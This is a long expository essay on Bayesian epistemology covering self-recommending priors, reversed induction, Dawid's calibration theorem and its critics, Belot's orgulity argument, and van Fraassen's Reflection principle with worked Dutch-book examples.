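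If that assumption is right, every coherent prior recommends itself under any good measure of accuracy, so the fact that a prior recommends itself is no reason to prefer it to another coherent prior.

The guarantee also covers only rival credences about the same questions. Someone with credences of 0.8 in heads and 0.2 in tails expects a total Brier penalty of 0.32. If her only credence were in the coin landing either heads or tails, she would be certain of it and expect a penalty of 0. Pérez Carballo proves that if rival credences may be about different questions, no reasonable measure lets every coherent reasoner expect her own credences to beat all rivals.

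### Induction in reverse

Suppose one person uses Laplace's rule and another swaps the counts, so that her credence in heads is (tails + 1) / (tosses + 2). After 7 heads in 8 tosses, he has a credence of 0.8 in another head and she has a credence of 0.2. A third person began by spreading his credence evenly over all possible sequences of tosses, so his credence in heads is still 0.5. The formula from the proof gives the penalties each expects for the next toss:

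| Person doing the estimating | Penalty for 0.8 | Penalty for 0.5 | Penalty for 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule (0.8) | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Even spread (0.5) | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Reversed rule (0.2) | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

Everyone expects to do best. The users of Laplace's rule and the reversed rule even agree on the numbers, with the names exchanged.

The reversed rule defines a coherent prior in the same way as Laplace's rule. The probability of a sequence is the product of the credences the rule gives to each toss's outcome in turn. For two heads, Laplace's rule gives 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, and the reversed rule gives 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6.

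| | Two heads | Heads, then tails | Tails, then heads | Two tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Reversed rule | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

Each row adds up to 1. The same construction works for any number of tosses, and conditioning on the tosses so far gives back the rule's credence for the next one. Oddly, the order of the tosses matters under the reversed prior. It gives heads-heads-tails a probability of 1/8 and heads-tails-heads a probability of 1/6, while Laplace's rule gives both 1/12. One could reject the reversed prior for this reason, but that would add a requirement beyond coherence.

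Reasoning in reverse is sometimes sensible. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* gives an example. Of the first nine balls drawn from an urn, three are red and six are white. If the urn's maker picked a fixed chance of red at random between 0 and 1, the probability that the next ball is red is 4/11. If the urn started with ten red and ten white balls, and nobody puts the drawn balls back, the probability is 7/11, because seven of the eleven remaining balls are red. The second calculation is right for that kind of urn, but a reasoner goes wrong by assuming, without good reason, that the world is like it.

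In *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, Beddor (2026) describes a man who becomes less confident that the next emerald will be green each time he sees a green one. Subjective Bayesians have to call him rational because his prior is coherent. Beddor instead builds on reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it tends to be true across relevantly similar situations. He proposes that a prior is justified if it reliably tracks features of the world.

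This can be grounds for faulting the man with the emeralds, but it doesn't give him a way to discover his mistake, or give anyone else a way to show from the inside that their own prior is reliable. Beddor imagines two people with the same basic beliefs about their surroundings, one in an ordinary world and one in a world where a demon makes appearances misleading. On a simple version of reliabilism, only the first person's beliefs are justified, though neither can tell the difference by reflection.

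### Arguments that support themselves

Philosophers had met the problem before Lewis, in arguments about induction. In the 1950s Max Black defended the argument that inductive reasoning has usually worked in the past, so it will probably work next time. He denied that this is circular in the ordinary sense, because its conclusion is not among its premises. But the argument uses the rule it supports, and philosophers call this *rule-circularity*. Wesley Salmon replied that a reversed rule can support itself in the same way, because it has usually failed in the past and so, by its own standard, will probably succeed next time.

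The coin illustrates Salmon's point. Suppose the single tail came last. Over the eight tosses, the average penalty was about 0.16 for the man using Laplace's rule and about 0.51 for the woman using the reversed rule. She can calculate these averages herself. But her prior already takes the tosses into account, and it still leads her to expect a penalty of 0.16 for herself on the next toss and 0.52 for him, so her poor record does not by itself give her a reason to change.

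In 2000, Jonathan Vogel described a related way of gaining trust too easily, now known as *bootstrapping*. In his example, a driver sees that her fuel gauge reads "full", concludes that the tank is full, and notes that the gauge was right this time. After doing this many times, she concludes that the gauge is reliable, although she has never checked it against the tank. In 2002, Stewart Cohen raised a similar difficulty for any theory on which people can gain knowledge from a source before they know that it is reliable.

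Conditioning prevents the driver's mistake. Suppose she starts with even odds that the gauge is always right or that it shows "full" and "empty" at random, and the tank is equally likely to be full or empty each time. Either reading then has probability one half whether or not the gauge works, so her odds stay even however many readings she takes. If she had also checked the tank with a dipstick ten times and found a match each time, the odds would rise to 1,024 to 1 in favour of the gauge, which the bootstrapper claims without making the checks.

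So a coherent reasoner won't come to trust a gauge merely by reading it. But her prior also determines how she interprets the dipstick and anything she might use to check it, so she has no independent way to check the prior as a whole.

### Examining one's reasoning with one's reasoning

Yudkowsky accepts that there is no independent way to check a prior. He admits that Bayesian updating does not solve the problem of induction, and he imagines beings who think that the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again. When asked why they keep using priors that never work, they reply, "Because it's never worked for us before!"

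He answers that people have to examine their reasoning with the reasoning they have, since they have nothing better. Refusing would only mean making less than their best effort. He contrasts this with declaring some assumption beyond question. People can also examine the principles they use in the examination, and if one comes out badly, they should change it and look again. In his example, religious people who lose their faith notice, while they still believe, that their prayers go unanswered, without first emptying their minds of religion.

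Yudkowsky also tries to distinguish this kind of reflection from plain circular argument. Suppose a sheet of paper reads "Everything on this sheet is true" and "The mass of a helium atom is 20 grams". Even someone who believed it could not explain how the mass of helium could have influenced what is on the paper. But we can explain how the world could have influenced the human brain. Natural selection would have eliminated creatures that expected the opposite of whatever had happened before, so it is at least plausible that brains evolved to learn from experience.

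This is a good answer to the complaint that a reasoner never learns anything by examining its own prior. Suppose someone gives even odds to the Laplace prior and the reversed prior, then sees seven heads followed by a tail. The Laplace prior gave that sequence a probability of 1/72 and the reversed prior gave it 1/45,360, so her odds are now 630 to 1 in favour of Laplace. She learned which of the two ways of predicting to trust by updating only her own prior.

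But she could learn this because her prior gave substantial probability to both possibilities. If she had started at a million to one in favour of the reversed prior, the same tosses would have left her still favouring it by about 1,600 to 1. Someone who gives the Laplace prior zero probability will keep it at zero whatever the tosses show. Yudkowsky's evolutionary argument would not persuade a thorough believer in reversed induction either, because she could agree that brains which learned from experience survived in the past and take that as a reason to expect them to fail from now on.

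Yudkowsky does not claim otherwise. He doubts that anyone will soon find a justification that starts from nothing, remarks that "there is no argument that you can explain to a rock", and relies on common sense to distinguish reflection from circular logic. His reply gives people with reasonable priors a good reason to keep examining them­selves, but no way to show that their priors are reasonable, because someone with an unreasonable prior can follow the same advice and be satisfied with that prior.

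### When a rival's answer is unknown

Every coherent prior recommends itself, but its owner may still want to exchange her credences for someone else's. The proof for the Brier score compares her credence with a particular number q. Demski agrees in *Reflective Bayesianism* that nobody should prefer a rival set of credences that they have fully spelled out, because they should already have adopted it. But a person can believe that someone else knows more without knowing what that person thinks. She can also expect a computation to improve on her credences before anyone has run it.

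Demski's example is a task that involves factoring numbers. Suppose someone who has not done the arithmetic gives a credence of 0.3 to "8,633 is prime". She expects a penalty of 0.21 for that credence, 0.22 for a credence of 0.2, and 0.30 for a credence of 0, so no particular number looks better than her own. Now she can run a program that reports 1 if the number is prime and 0 if it is not. If she is sure that the program is accurate, she expects its answer to have a penalty of 0, whatever the answer is. Even if it errs 5% of the time, she expects a penalty of only 0.05. She should be glad to replace her credence with its output before seeing what the output is. (The number is 89 × 97.)

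A forecaster who would like to have the credences of a colleague with a barometer is in a similar position, and a general theorem covers the value of free evidence. But the colleague has observed something new, whereas the program has only calculated. Standard probability theory leaves no room for learning by calculation, because it requires credence 1 in every logical truth. A strictly coherent prior would have given "8,633 is prime" a credence of 0 from the start. Demski takes the factoring case as grounds for thinking that some justified changes of belief are not Bayesian updates.

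Demski uses it to criticise an argument about updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy with the highest expected value under its prior. According to the argument, no other policy can look better to such an agent, so it will never want to become a different kind of agent. Demski replies that an agent with limited computing power may not know what its own calculations will lead it to do, and might prefer to commit now to a reasonably good choice. Its present estimate of a policy's value can also differ from the average it would get by working through all the possibilities in its prior. And a rival policy may involve thinking for longer, so that the actions it recommends depend on facts the agent has not yet worked out. The agent could therefore choose to become one that thinks for longer and ends up with a completely different policy.

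## Forecasters who are certain they will be calibrated, from 1982

A coherent reasoner expects her credences to beat any rival set she can spell out, but she could still expect to do badly. Expecting to be calibrated is a stronger claim, because calibration depends on how often the events actually happen. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician Philip Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster who learns the outcome of each forecast gives probability 1 to being calibrated in the long run. He thought this result counted against the theory of coherence.

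### Dawid's theorem

Each evening a forecaster announces her probability that it will rain the next day. She knows all the weather so far, so this probability is her prior conditioned on that record.

To test her, someone selects a set of days and compares her average forecast for those days with the proportion on which it rained. He may use any selection rule that can be applied to a day before anyone knows that day's weather, such as "Mondays", "days after rain" or "days when she says about 30%". He may not use "days that turn out dry", because none of those days has rain, whatever she forecasts.

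Let yᵢ be 1 if it rains on the i-th selected day and 0 if it doesn't, and let fᵢ be her forecast for that day. Dawid's theorem states that, if the rule selects infinitely many days, her prior gives probability 1 to

[(y₁ − f₁) + (y₂ − f₂) + … + (yₙ − fₙ)] / n → 0.

She is therefore certain that it will rain on about 30% of the days when she gives rain a chance of about 30%. She is also certain of passing every test that a computer program could set, because there are only countably many programs, and if each of countably many events has probability 1, then the probability that they all happen is also 1.

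The proof treats each forecast as a bet. On every selected day she pays fᵢ for a ticket worth 1 if it rains. By her own credences her expected gain is 0, whatever has happened before, so her running total is a martingale. The expected square of a single gain is fᵢ(1 − fᵢ), which is at most 1/4. Because each bet is fair given the earlier ones, the expected squares add, so the expected square of the total after n bets is at most n/4. The total is typically no larger than √n/2, and the average gain no larger than 1/(2√n). For 10,000 days that is half a percentage point, and the probability of an average gain or loss above five points is at most 1%.

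This shows that the gap is probably small at any one late date. To show that it tends to 0, Dawid reduces the stake on the n-th bet to 1/n. The expected square of the total then never exceeds ¼(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), or about 0.41, however long the betting continues. A martingale with such a bound converges with probability 1, and a standard lemma implies that the average gap at full stakes then tends to 0.

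The theorem assumes feedback, meaning that the forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast. The earlier observer, who gives even odds to a coin's landing heads two thirds or one third of the time, would say 50% for every toss if she had to forecast them all in advance. She would be certain to be miscalibrated, because neither bias makes heads come up half the time. With feedback, her forecasts would move towards the actual bias. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, reviewed the conditions under which a coherent person expects to be calibrated. Without feedback, someone who treats a set of events as interchangeable expects to be calibrated only if she also considers them independent.

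### Why a poor record changes nothing

Dawid describes a forecaster who, every evening, names a temperature that he thinks the next day's maximum has a 50% chance of exceeding. Suppose the maximum exceeds it on 80% of a very large number of days. By his own credences, each day had a 50% chance whatever came before, like a toss of a fair coin, so this record was almost impossible. Yet he still thinks the next day's maximum has a 50% chance of exceeding the temperature he names.

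Dawid argues that a forecaster cannot coherently fix his miscalibration by recalibrating. Suppose it has rained on only 20% of the days when he said 30%, so he considers saying 20% in future. His 30% for tomorrow already takes his whole record into account, so changing it to 20% would give him two credences in one event on the same information. As *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) explains, a coherent Bayesian can learn something about the sequence from his miscalibration, but he will never conclude from it that he should change his method of inference.

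The observer who allows only for the two biases is in this position if her coin is actually fair. Her forecasts are nearly always close to 2/3 or 1/3, but heads comes up about half the time whichever she forecasts.

Dawid was reluctant to accept this. He found some version of "Cromwell's rule" compelling, which was Dennis Lindley's name for the requirement that nothing possible should have probability 0. But coherence required forecasters to give probability 0 to permanent miscalibration, even though forecasters are often miscalibrated. He concluded that a forecaster should treat his own prior as a statistician treats a system for medical diagnosis, using it while it works and replacing it when it clearly fails. He admitted that this would be incoherent and was not guaranteed to produce better forecasts.

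In a comment published with the paper, Joseph Kadane replied that coherence is a mild requirement and was never meant to make beliefs fit the world. Someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and no even-numbered day is coherent. Kadane also doubted that anyone could state a prior covering every future observation and discovery. Someone who did would already have decided how to respond to any record, so it is unclear why a bad record should make her reconsider. This is a fair defence of coherence, but it makes the theorem less reassuring, since the forecaster in the rain example is as certain of being calibrated as any other coherent forecaster.

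Dawid identified a case in which the expectation is justified. If one of the processes in the forecaster's model generates the weather, and her prior leaves none of them out, then under mild conditions her forecasts will almost certainly be calibrated.

### A sequence that defeats any given forecaster

At the end of his paper, Dawid wondered whether some unusual prior might be calibrated on every possible sequence. Oakes (1985) showed in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that none is. For any prior, the actual chance of rain could depend on the forecast but never equal it. For example, the chance could be 80% when the forecast is 30%, and 30% when the forecast is 70%. If the forecaster then says 30% on infinitely many days, it will rain on about 80% of them.

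Dawid's published comment on Oakes's paper gives a version without chances. Let the outcome be 1 exactly when the forecast of a 1 is below one half, and 0 otherwise. Against Laplace's rule, (ones + 1) / (days + 2), this produces the alternating sequence:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of a 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/5 | 1/2 | 3/7 |
| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

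We can see why calibration fails, for Laplace's rule or any other rule, by dividing the days into those with forecasts of at least one half and those with lower forecasts. Dawid's theorem allows this division because the division depends only on the forecasts.

1. On the high-forecast days the outcome is always 0. The average forecast is at least 1/2, so it is too high by at least 1/2.
2. On the low-forecast days the outcome is always 1. The average forecast is below 1/2, so it is too low by more than 1/2.
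3. At least one of the groups contains infinitely many days, and in that group the gap never shrinks.

A cruder test can miss the failure. The forecasts in the table all approach 1/2, and half of the outcomes are 1, so someone who groups all the days with a forecast of "about 50%" will find nothing wrong.

The forecaster gives this sequence probability 0 because her credence in each outcome was at most 1/2. A 1 occurs when her credence in a 1 is below 1/2, and a 0 occurs otherwise. Her probability for the first n outcomes is the product of these credences, so it is at most 1/2ⁿ, which is below one in a million for twenty days and approaches 0 as n grows.

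She cannot avoid this by giving the defeating sequence positive probability. Suppose she splits her credence evenly between Laplace's prior and certainty that the digits will alternate 0, 1, 0, 1. Her probability that the first digit is 1 falls to 1/4, so the defeating sequence now begins with a 1. This rules out the alternation, and the sequence continues 0, 0, 1, 0, 1. A reasoner who gives a sequence positive probability will predict its digits with growing confidence as it unfolds, so that sequence cannot be the one that defeats her. Hilary Putnam used a similar construction against computable priors in 1963.

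Real weather does not depend on forecasts in this way, but the defeating sequence is one of many. Mark Schervish, in another comment on Oakes, proved that every forecaster fails on uncountably many sequences, and that uncountably many sequences defeat all computable forecasters at once. According to Belot's *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (2013), Schervish concluded that "noncalibrability is as much the normal state as calibrability". Dawid answered that every computable Bayesian forecaster gives total probability 0 to the sequences that defeat all computable forecasters, so they must be sparse in some sense. This is a weak defence of the forecasters, because it uses their own priors to measure how rare their failures are.

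### Calibration by random choice

The defeating sequence requires an opponent who knows which side of one half each forecast will fall on. Foster and Vohra, in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), let the forecaster choose her forecasts partly at random. The opponent may know her method and everything that has happened so far, but must choose each day's outcome without knowing that day's random choice. Foster and Vohra proved that a suitable method makes the expected calibration error tend to 0 on every sequence. This error is the average squared difference between each forecast and the frequency of rain on the days with that forecast.

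One simple method of this kind allows only the forecasts 0%, 10%, 20% and so on to 100%. For each forecast, the forecaster keeps a running error, which is the number of rainy days among the days she gave that forecast minus the number the forecast implied. The error at 0% cannot be negative, and the error at 100% cannot be positive. If some forecast has an error of exactly 0, she can use it. Otherwise, there must be two neighbouring forecasts where it has rained too often after the lower one and too rarely after the upper one.

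Suppose the error at 40% is +6 and the error at 50% is −3. She then says 40% with probability 1/3 and 50% with probability 2/3, so that the errors cancel on average. The sum of the squared errors rises by an average of about 0.69 if it rains and about 0.62 if it stays dry. An opponent who knew she would say 40% could have made it rain, raising that error from 6 to 6.6 and the sum by 7.56. If a forecast stayed ten points off on a fixed share of all days, its error would grow in proportion to the number of days, and its squared error in proportion to the square of that number. Choosing at random prevents this, apart from a small error that a finer scale reduces. Gupta and Ramdas (2022) prove in *Faster online calibration without randomization* that the best error rate such methods can achieve in general is of order 1/√T after T forecasts, so ten times the precision takes a hundred times as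 many days.

This guarantee holds on every sequence, whatever anyone's prior, so it is much more reliable than a forecaster's certainty that she will be calibrated. But someone who knows nothing about the weather can achieve it too. If it rains on alternate days, a constant forecast of 50% is as well calibrated as forecasting 100% and 0% in turn. To show what calibration misses, Foster and Hart (2023) split the Brier penalty into the calibration error and a second term, which measures how much outcomes vary among days with the same forecast. The second term is 0 for the alternating forecasts and 0.25 for the constant one, the same as for someone predicting a fair coin.

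Stricter tests help somewhat. The constant forecast of 50% fails a test restricted to days after a rainy day, because it never rains on those days. *Experts Don't Cheat* reports a 2003 result that randomised, computable methods can achieve long-run calibration on every computable selection of days, which would include the days after rain. It is harder to see what such a forecaster *believes*. If a forecast of 50% would have been 40% had a random choice gone differently, it is not a credence in the ordinary sense, nor is it offered as one.

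### Belot's charge of arrogance

Bayesians are certain of more than calibration. Suppose a reasoner sees an endless sequence of digits one at a time and wonders whether some statement about the whole sequence is true. Her prior gives probability 1 to her credence in the statement tending to 1 if it is true and to 0 if it is false. Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, argues that this theorem counts against Bayesianism as an account of rationality. ("Orgulity" is an old word for pride.)

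No finite number of digits can settle the statement that every digit from some point on is 0. Suppose a woman gives even odds to two sources of the digits. The first tosses a fair coin forever. The second does the same but has a 10% chance of breaking before each digit, after which it produces only zeros. An opponent can mislead her by showing zeros until her credence in the statement passes one half, then showing a 1, and repeating this forever. A 1 at the tenth digit reduces her credence to 26%, and four zeros bring it back up to 55%. A 1 at the hundredth digit reduces it to less than 0.003%, but eighteen zeros still bring it up to 56%. The statement is false, because the 1s never stop, but her credence keeps returning to more than one half. Belot says such a sequence "flummoxes" the prior.

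She is certain this will not happen because, given either of her two sources, she will converge to the truth with probability 1. A fair coin would need longer and longer runs of zeros to keep misleading her, and the second source eventually breaks. Neither source has a positive chance of producing a sequence that keeps misleading her.

Belot proves that on questions like this every prior fails on infinitely many sequences, and that however a sequence begins, some continuation leads to failure. He also proves the stronger result that open-minded priors, for which no finite evidence settles the question permanently, fail on topologically *typical* sequences. Topologists can define typicality with a game in which two players take turns adding a block of digits of any length to a sequence. A property is typical if the second player can ensure that the resulting endless sequence has it, whatever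 the first player does. To make the woman above fail, the second player on each turn adds zeros until her credence passes one half, and then adds a 1.

The same game shows that miscalibration is typical for every forecaster. On each turn, the second player adds defeating digits until the average gap in either the high or the low group is at least 1/4.

Belot objects that Bayesians must be certain they will succeed. He does not blame them for failing, since other methods face the same difficulty on such questions. Bayesians are also as certain of success on hard problems as on easy ones. A coherent reasoner will, with probability 1, learn a coin's bias, whatever it is, provided her prior leaves out no range of biases. David Freedman showed in 1963 that learning can fail for a process with infinitely many possible outcomes. For any two hypotheses about the chances, there is a prior that gives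 positive probability to every neighbourhood of the first, yet leads a reasoner who holds it to become certain of the second when the first is true. She too would start out certain of converging to the truth.

On Belot's account, a Bayesian choosing among priors is not allowed to think, "This one suits the problem, but there is some chance that it will mislead me for ever", even though that might be a reasonable thought. Belot denies that these failures are merely sceptical scenarios, like the possibility that life is a dream, which people are entitled to ignore. The reason given is that observation would eventually rule out every false hypothesis about which sequence is the actual one. Banning open-minded priors would not help either, since the result about calibration applies to all priors.

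### Replies to Belot

Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues, in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* (2018), object to using topology as a guide to what a reasonable person should take seriously. A fair coin has probability 1 of landing heads half the time in the long run, but the sequences in which this happens are topologically atypical. In the game above, the second player can add enough 0s to push the overall frequency of 1s close to 0, then enough 1s to push it close to 1, getting closer each time. So in a topologically typical sequence, the frequency swings between 0 and 1 forever. Matching one's credences to topology seems immodest, because it would mean being certain of this for every sequence of events, whatever the evidence.

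Nielsen and Stewart, in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity* (2019), think this misses Belot's point. Belot says only that rationality should permit people to give typical failures positive probability, not that they must do so. Nielsen and Stewart have some sympathy with the doubts about topology, but they think defenders of the argument still need to explain when confidence ought to follow typicality. Without that explanation, calling the failures "typical" adds little to the fact that defeating sequences exist and every prior gives them probability 0.

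Another reply is to drop *countable additivity*, an assumption behind the theorems. It requires the probability that one of an endless list of mutually exclusive possibilities is true to equal the sum of their separate probabilities. Bruno de Finetti rejected it as a requirement of rationality because it rules out a fair lottery with one ticket for every whole number. The tickets' probabilities would have to sum to 1, but equal probabilities would sum to infinity if they were positive and to 0 if they were 0. Elga (2016), in *Bayesian humility*, argues that Bayesians who agree with de Finetti are free to doubt that they will converge to the truth. *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity* (2026) examines how convergence depends on additivity.

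In Elga's example, an agent gives even odds to two hypotheses about a sequence of coin tosses. Under the first, it treats every finite run as coming from a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, but is certain that the long-run frequency of heads is 10%. The second hypothesis swaps the two percentages. If the long-run frequency is 10%, the agent will eventually see mostly tails and become convinced that it is 90%. Cisewski and colleagues dispute this analysis because the agent is certain at every stage that the change from one frequency to the other still lies ahead, so it gives probability 0 to ever having seen the misleading tosses.

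Cisewski and colleagues offer a clearer case of doubt about converging. An agent thinks that every finite run will look like tosses of a fair coin but that the long-run frequency will be either 10% or 90%, with even odds. It knows in advance that its credence in each frequency will stay at one half forever. They accept that such priors are possible but consider this one unreasonable, because no evidence could teach the agent anything about which frequency is correct. In their view, modesty is better judged by whether people who disagree can reach agreement through shared evidence. They rely on a 1962 theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins. If two people have countably additive priors that agree on which events have probability 0, then under a mild technical condition both are certain that their credences will merge as they see the same evidence. The theorem does not cover two forecasters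 who are each certain of a different fixed table of frequencies, and shared evidence would never bring them to agree.

Weatherson (2015) accepts Belot's argument against Bayesians with precise credences but denies that it extends neatly to those who represent uncertainty with imprecise ones. He takes this as a reason to prefer imprecise credences.

### What the certainty is worth

Nielsen and Stewart also prove that any set of coherent credences about finite runs of digits is compatible with giving probability 1 to everything topologically typical, provided countable additivity is not required. Combined with Belot's result, this means that two forecasters could announce the same credence every day, on every possible sequence, while one is certain of being calibrated in the long run and the other is certain of not being. They would agree about any finite period and disagree only about the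 infinite limit, which neither will ever observe. For example, both would give a probability of at least 99% that the average of their first 10,000 forecasts will be within five percentage points of the actual frequency.

A forecaster's certainty that she will be calibrated in the long run is therefore almost no evidence that her forecasts are reliable. Every countably additive prior makes its owner certain of this, so a bad forecaster is about as likely to be certain as a good one. Her prediction about the first 10,000 days is more useful because it can fail. If she finds a gap of twenty points, she has good reason to suspect her prior, as Dawid urged, but she cannot act on that suspicion by conditioning.

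## Deferring to one's future beliefs, from 1984

A forecaster who is certain of being calibrated is making a claim about an endless run of days. Her trust in what she will believe tomorrow is easier to examine. In his 1984 paper *Belief and the Will*, van Fraassen proposed that people should treat their future selves as experts. If C₀ is a person's credence today and C₁ is her credence tomorrow, his principle, which he called Reflection, requires that

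C₀(A | C₁(A) = r) = r.

Under van Fraassen's reflection principle, a reasoner should give rain a credence of 0.75 now on the supposition that she will give it 0.75 tomorrow. Her credence today should therefore equal her expected credence tomorrow. Green and Hitchcock (1994) explain in *Reflections on reflection* that van Fraassen linked the principle to his view that someone who states a credence is making a commitment rather than describing herself.

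Van Fraassen later gave a simpler case for this deference in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (1995). A weather forecaster announces a 50% chance of rain on the evening news, but his manual for revising the forecast overnight will give a figure below 20% by morning, whatever data come in. He can already see that evening that something is wrong with his procedures. Van Fraassen concluded that a person's present opinion must at least lie within the range of opinions she thinks she may come to hold.

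### Deriving the principle

Briggs shows that Reflection follows from the rules of probability for a certain kind of careful learner. Suppose what the learner learns by tomorrow will be one of the statements E₁, …, Eₙ.

1. She knows her own present credences, including her credence in A given each Eᵢ. She can therefore list the statements that would take her credence in A to r.
2. She is certain that she will update by conditioning. So her credence tomorrow will be r exactly when the statement she learns is on the list.
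3. She is certain that exactly one of the statements is true, and that this is the one she will learn. So she will learn a statement on the list exactly when one of those statements is true.
4. For her, "my credence in A will be r" is therefore equivalent to "one of the listed statements is true". Her credence in A given each of them is r. Since no two of them can be true together, her credence in A given that one of them is true is an average of these values, which is also r.

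For example, suppose the forecaster's barometer will fall quickly with probability 0.16, fall slowly with probability 0.24, or otherwise stay steady. The probability of a quick fall with rain is 0.12, and the probability of a slow fall with rain is 0.18. Seeing either kind of fall would make her credence in rain 0.75. Her current credence in rain, given that she will end up at 0.75, is (0.12 + 0.18) / (0.16 + 0.24), which is also 0.75.

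The argument needs all of the first three steps. If she does not know her own credences, she cannot tell which readings would lead to 0.75. If she might not update by conditioning, she could reach 0.75 through wishful thinking. If she might misread the dial, she could reach it on a day when the barometer is steady.

The first assumption, perfect knowledge of one's own credences, looks out of place. It has little to do with the ordinary reason for deferring to one's future self, which is that she will know more and will reason well. Bronfman therefore replaces it with a formally weaker assumption, that the person trusts herself. This brings the derivation closer to the ordinary reason, but the argument for one kind of self-trust now has another kind as a premise.

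### A drug that makes people believe they can fly

David Christensen imagined a drug, LSQ, that makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who is certain that she will take it tonight is certain that tomorrow she will be 99% confident she can fly. Reflection then requires her to be 99% confident of it now.

She is not certain that she will update by conditioning on true evidence, so the derivation does not apply to her. Briggs offers a corrected rule:

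C₀(A | C₁(A) = r) = r − D.

Here D is the amount by which she expects r to exceed the credence that true evidence would support. The rule follows from the probability axioms alone. The rule gives Reflection if D is 0, and something close to it if she expects to be only slightly overconfident.

Suppose her credence that she can fly is 0.01 unless she gets astonishing evidence, which would rightly raise it to 0.99. She thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting such evidence by tomorrow. If she also thinks there is a 10% chance that someone will slip her the drug, then a credence of 0.99 tomorrow would almost certainly be due to the drug. Her credence now that she can fly, given that she will have a credence of 0.99 tomorrow, should therefore be about 0.011. If she instead thinks the chance of being drugged is one in a million, the astonishing evidence is the more likely cause, and her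 conditional credence should be about 0.98.

A person can also satisfy Reflection while expecting to reason badly. If she thinks she is as likely to overestimate the force of her evidence as to underestimate it, the expected errors may cancel, making D equal 0. Briggs calls this a lucky coincidence, since the person obeys Reflection only because she lacks information about how she will go wrong.

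### The Dutch book and what it reveals

Van Fraassen's argument in 1984 used a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that each look fair to a person when she makes them but together lose her money whatever happens. Suppose a woman thinks there is an even chance that she will take LSQ tonight. Given that she will be 99% confident of flying tomorrow, her present credence in flying is 0.01. A bookmaker offers her three bets:

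- Today she sells him, for 1 cent, a ticket that pays $1 if she can fly. The sale is void unless she is 99% confident tomorrow.
- Today she bets 49 cents at even odds that she will be 99% confident tomorrow.
- Tomorrow, if she is 99% confident, she buys the ticket back for 99 cents.

| | She takes the drug | She does not |
|---|---|---|
| Selling the ticket and buying it back | −$0.98 | $0 |
| Even-odds bet | +$0.49 | −$0.49 |
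| Total | −$0.49 | −$0.49 |

The standard argument for conditioning has the same form. Suppose the forecaster's credence in rain given a falling barometer is 0.75, but she plans to move to 0.60 if she sees it fall. A bookmaker sells her a rain ticket for 75 cents, void unless the barometer falls. If it falls, he buys the ticket back for 60 cents. With a suitable side bet on the barometer, she loses 6 cents whatever happens. So if the drug case discredits the argument for Reflection, it seems to discredit the argument for conditioning too.

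Christensen was willing to give up both. He thought that a person's beliefs at different times need not agree, any more than two people's beliefs must. Briggs replies that people could not plan or draw inferences if their earlier and later selves fitted together no better than strangers do, and proposes a way to tell incoherence from *self-doubt*, the suspicion that one's beliefs are or will be incoherent. Briggs considers the bets that a person's credences lead her to make, and how they would turn out in other possible worlds, including worlds where her credences are different. If the bets lose in every world, she is incoherent, but if they lose only in worlds where she has her actual credences, they reveal self-doubt.

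The forecaster who plans to move to 0.60 is incoherent by this test. Briggs assumes that she cannot mistake her evidence, so the test covers only worlds with the reading she actually gets, and she loses 6 cents in all of them. If the other woman does not take the drug, she makes only the first two bets. Those bets would have gained her 50 cents in a world where she took the drug and could not fly, so they do not lose in every world. If she does take the drug, she also makes the third bet and loses in every world, but by then she has actually changed her credences without evidence.

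This result seems right. Someone who has heard about the drug should distrust what she will believe after taking it, and her distrust is no more a mistake than an author's belief that her book contains an error.

### Not knowing one's own credences

The drug impairs a person's judgment, but Reflection can also fail for someone who learns only truths. Zollman and Dorst (2024), in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, describe a woman whose credence that a fair coin will land heads is 0.5. Tomorrow she will become certain of heads if it lands heads, but if it lands tails she will learn nothing and stay at 0.5. Her expected credence tomorrow is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, which is higher than her credence today. Raising today's credence to 0.75 would raise the expected credence to about 0.94, and she could satisfy Reflection this way only by becoming certain of heads.

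Anyone in her position who knew her own credences could reason, "I'm still at 0.5, so the coin must have landed tails." She might fail to do this in two ways. She might be *unstable*, so that after tails she starts to take seriously a possibility she had ruled out, that the coin landed heads and she didn't find out. Or she might be *non-introspective*, so that after tails she is not sure whether her credence is 0.5 or 1.

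A bookmaker can try to exploit either woman if she posts her credences as prices. Today he buys from her, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays $1 on heads. Tomorrow, if her price is still 50 cents, he sells her two such tickets. If the coin landed heads, she loses 50 cents because she pays out $1 on a ticket she sold for 50 cents. If it landed tails, she also loses 50 cents because she spent $1 on two worthless tickets and received only 50 cents for the one she sold.

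The non-introspective woman can avoid losing money by noticing the price she is about to post and inferring that the coin landed tails. But then she knows her own credences and no longer violates Reflection. So her violation either disappears as soon as she acts on her credences or costs her money. If the bookmaker must decide in advance which bets he will offer each day, he cannot be sure of beating her, although he can still beat the unstable woman.

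Zollman and Dorst do not settle which version of the argument is the right test of coherence. They trace the disagreement to a background assumption that people act reliably on their credences and know that they do. Anyone who meets this condition can discover her credences by watching what she does. If someone's actions reflect her credences with random noise, taking an even-odds bet shows only that her credence is *probably* at least one half, and she may still not know what it is.

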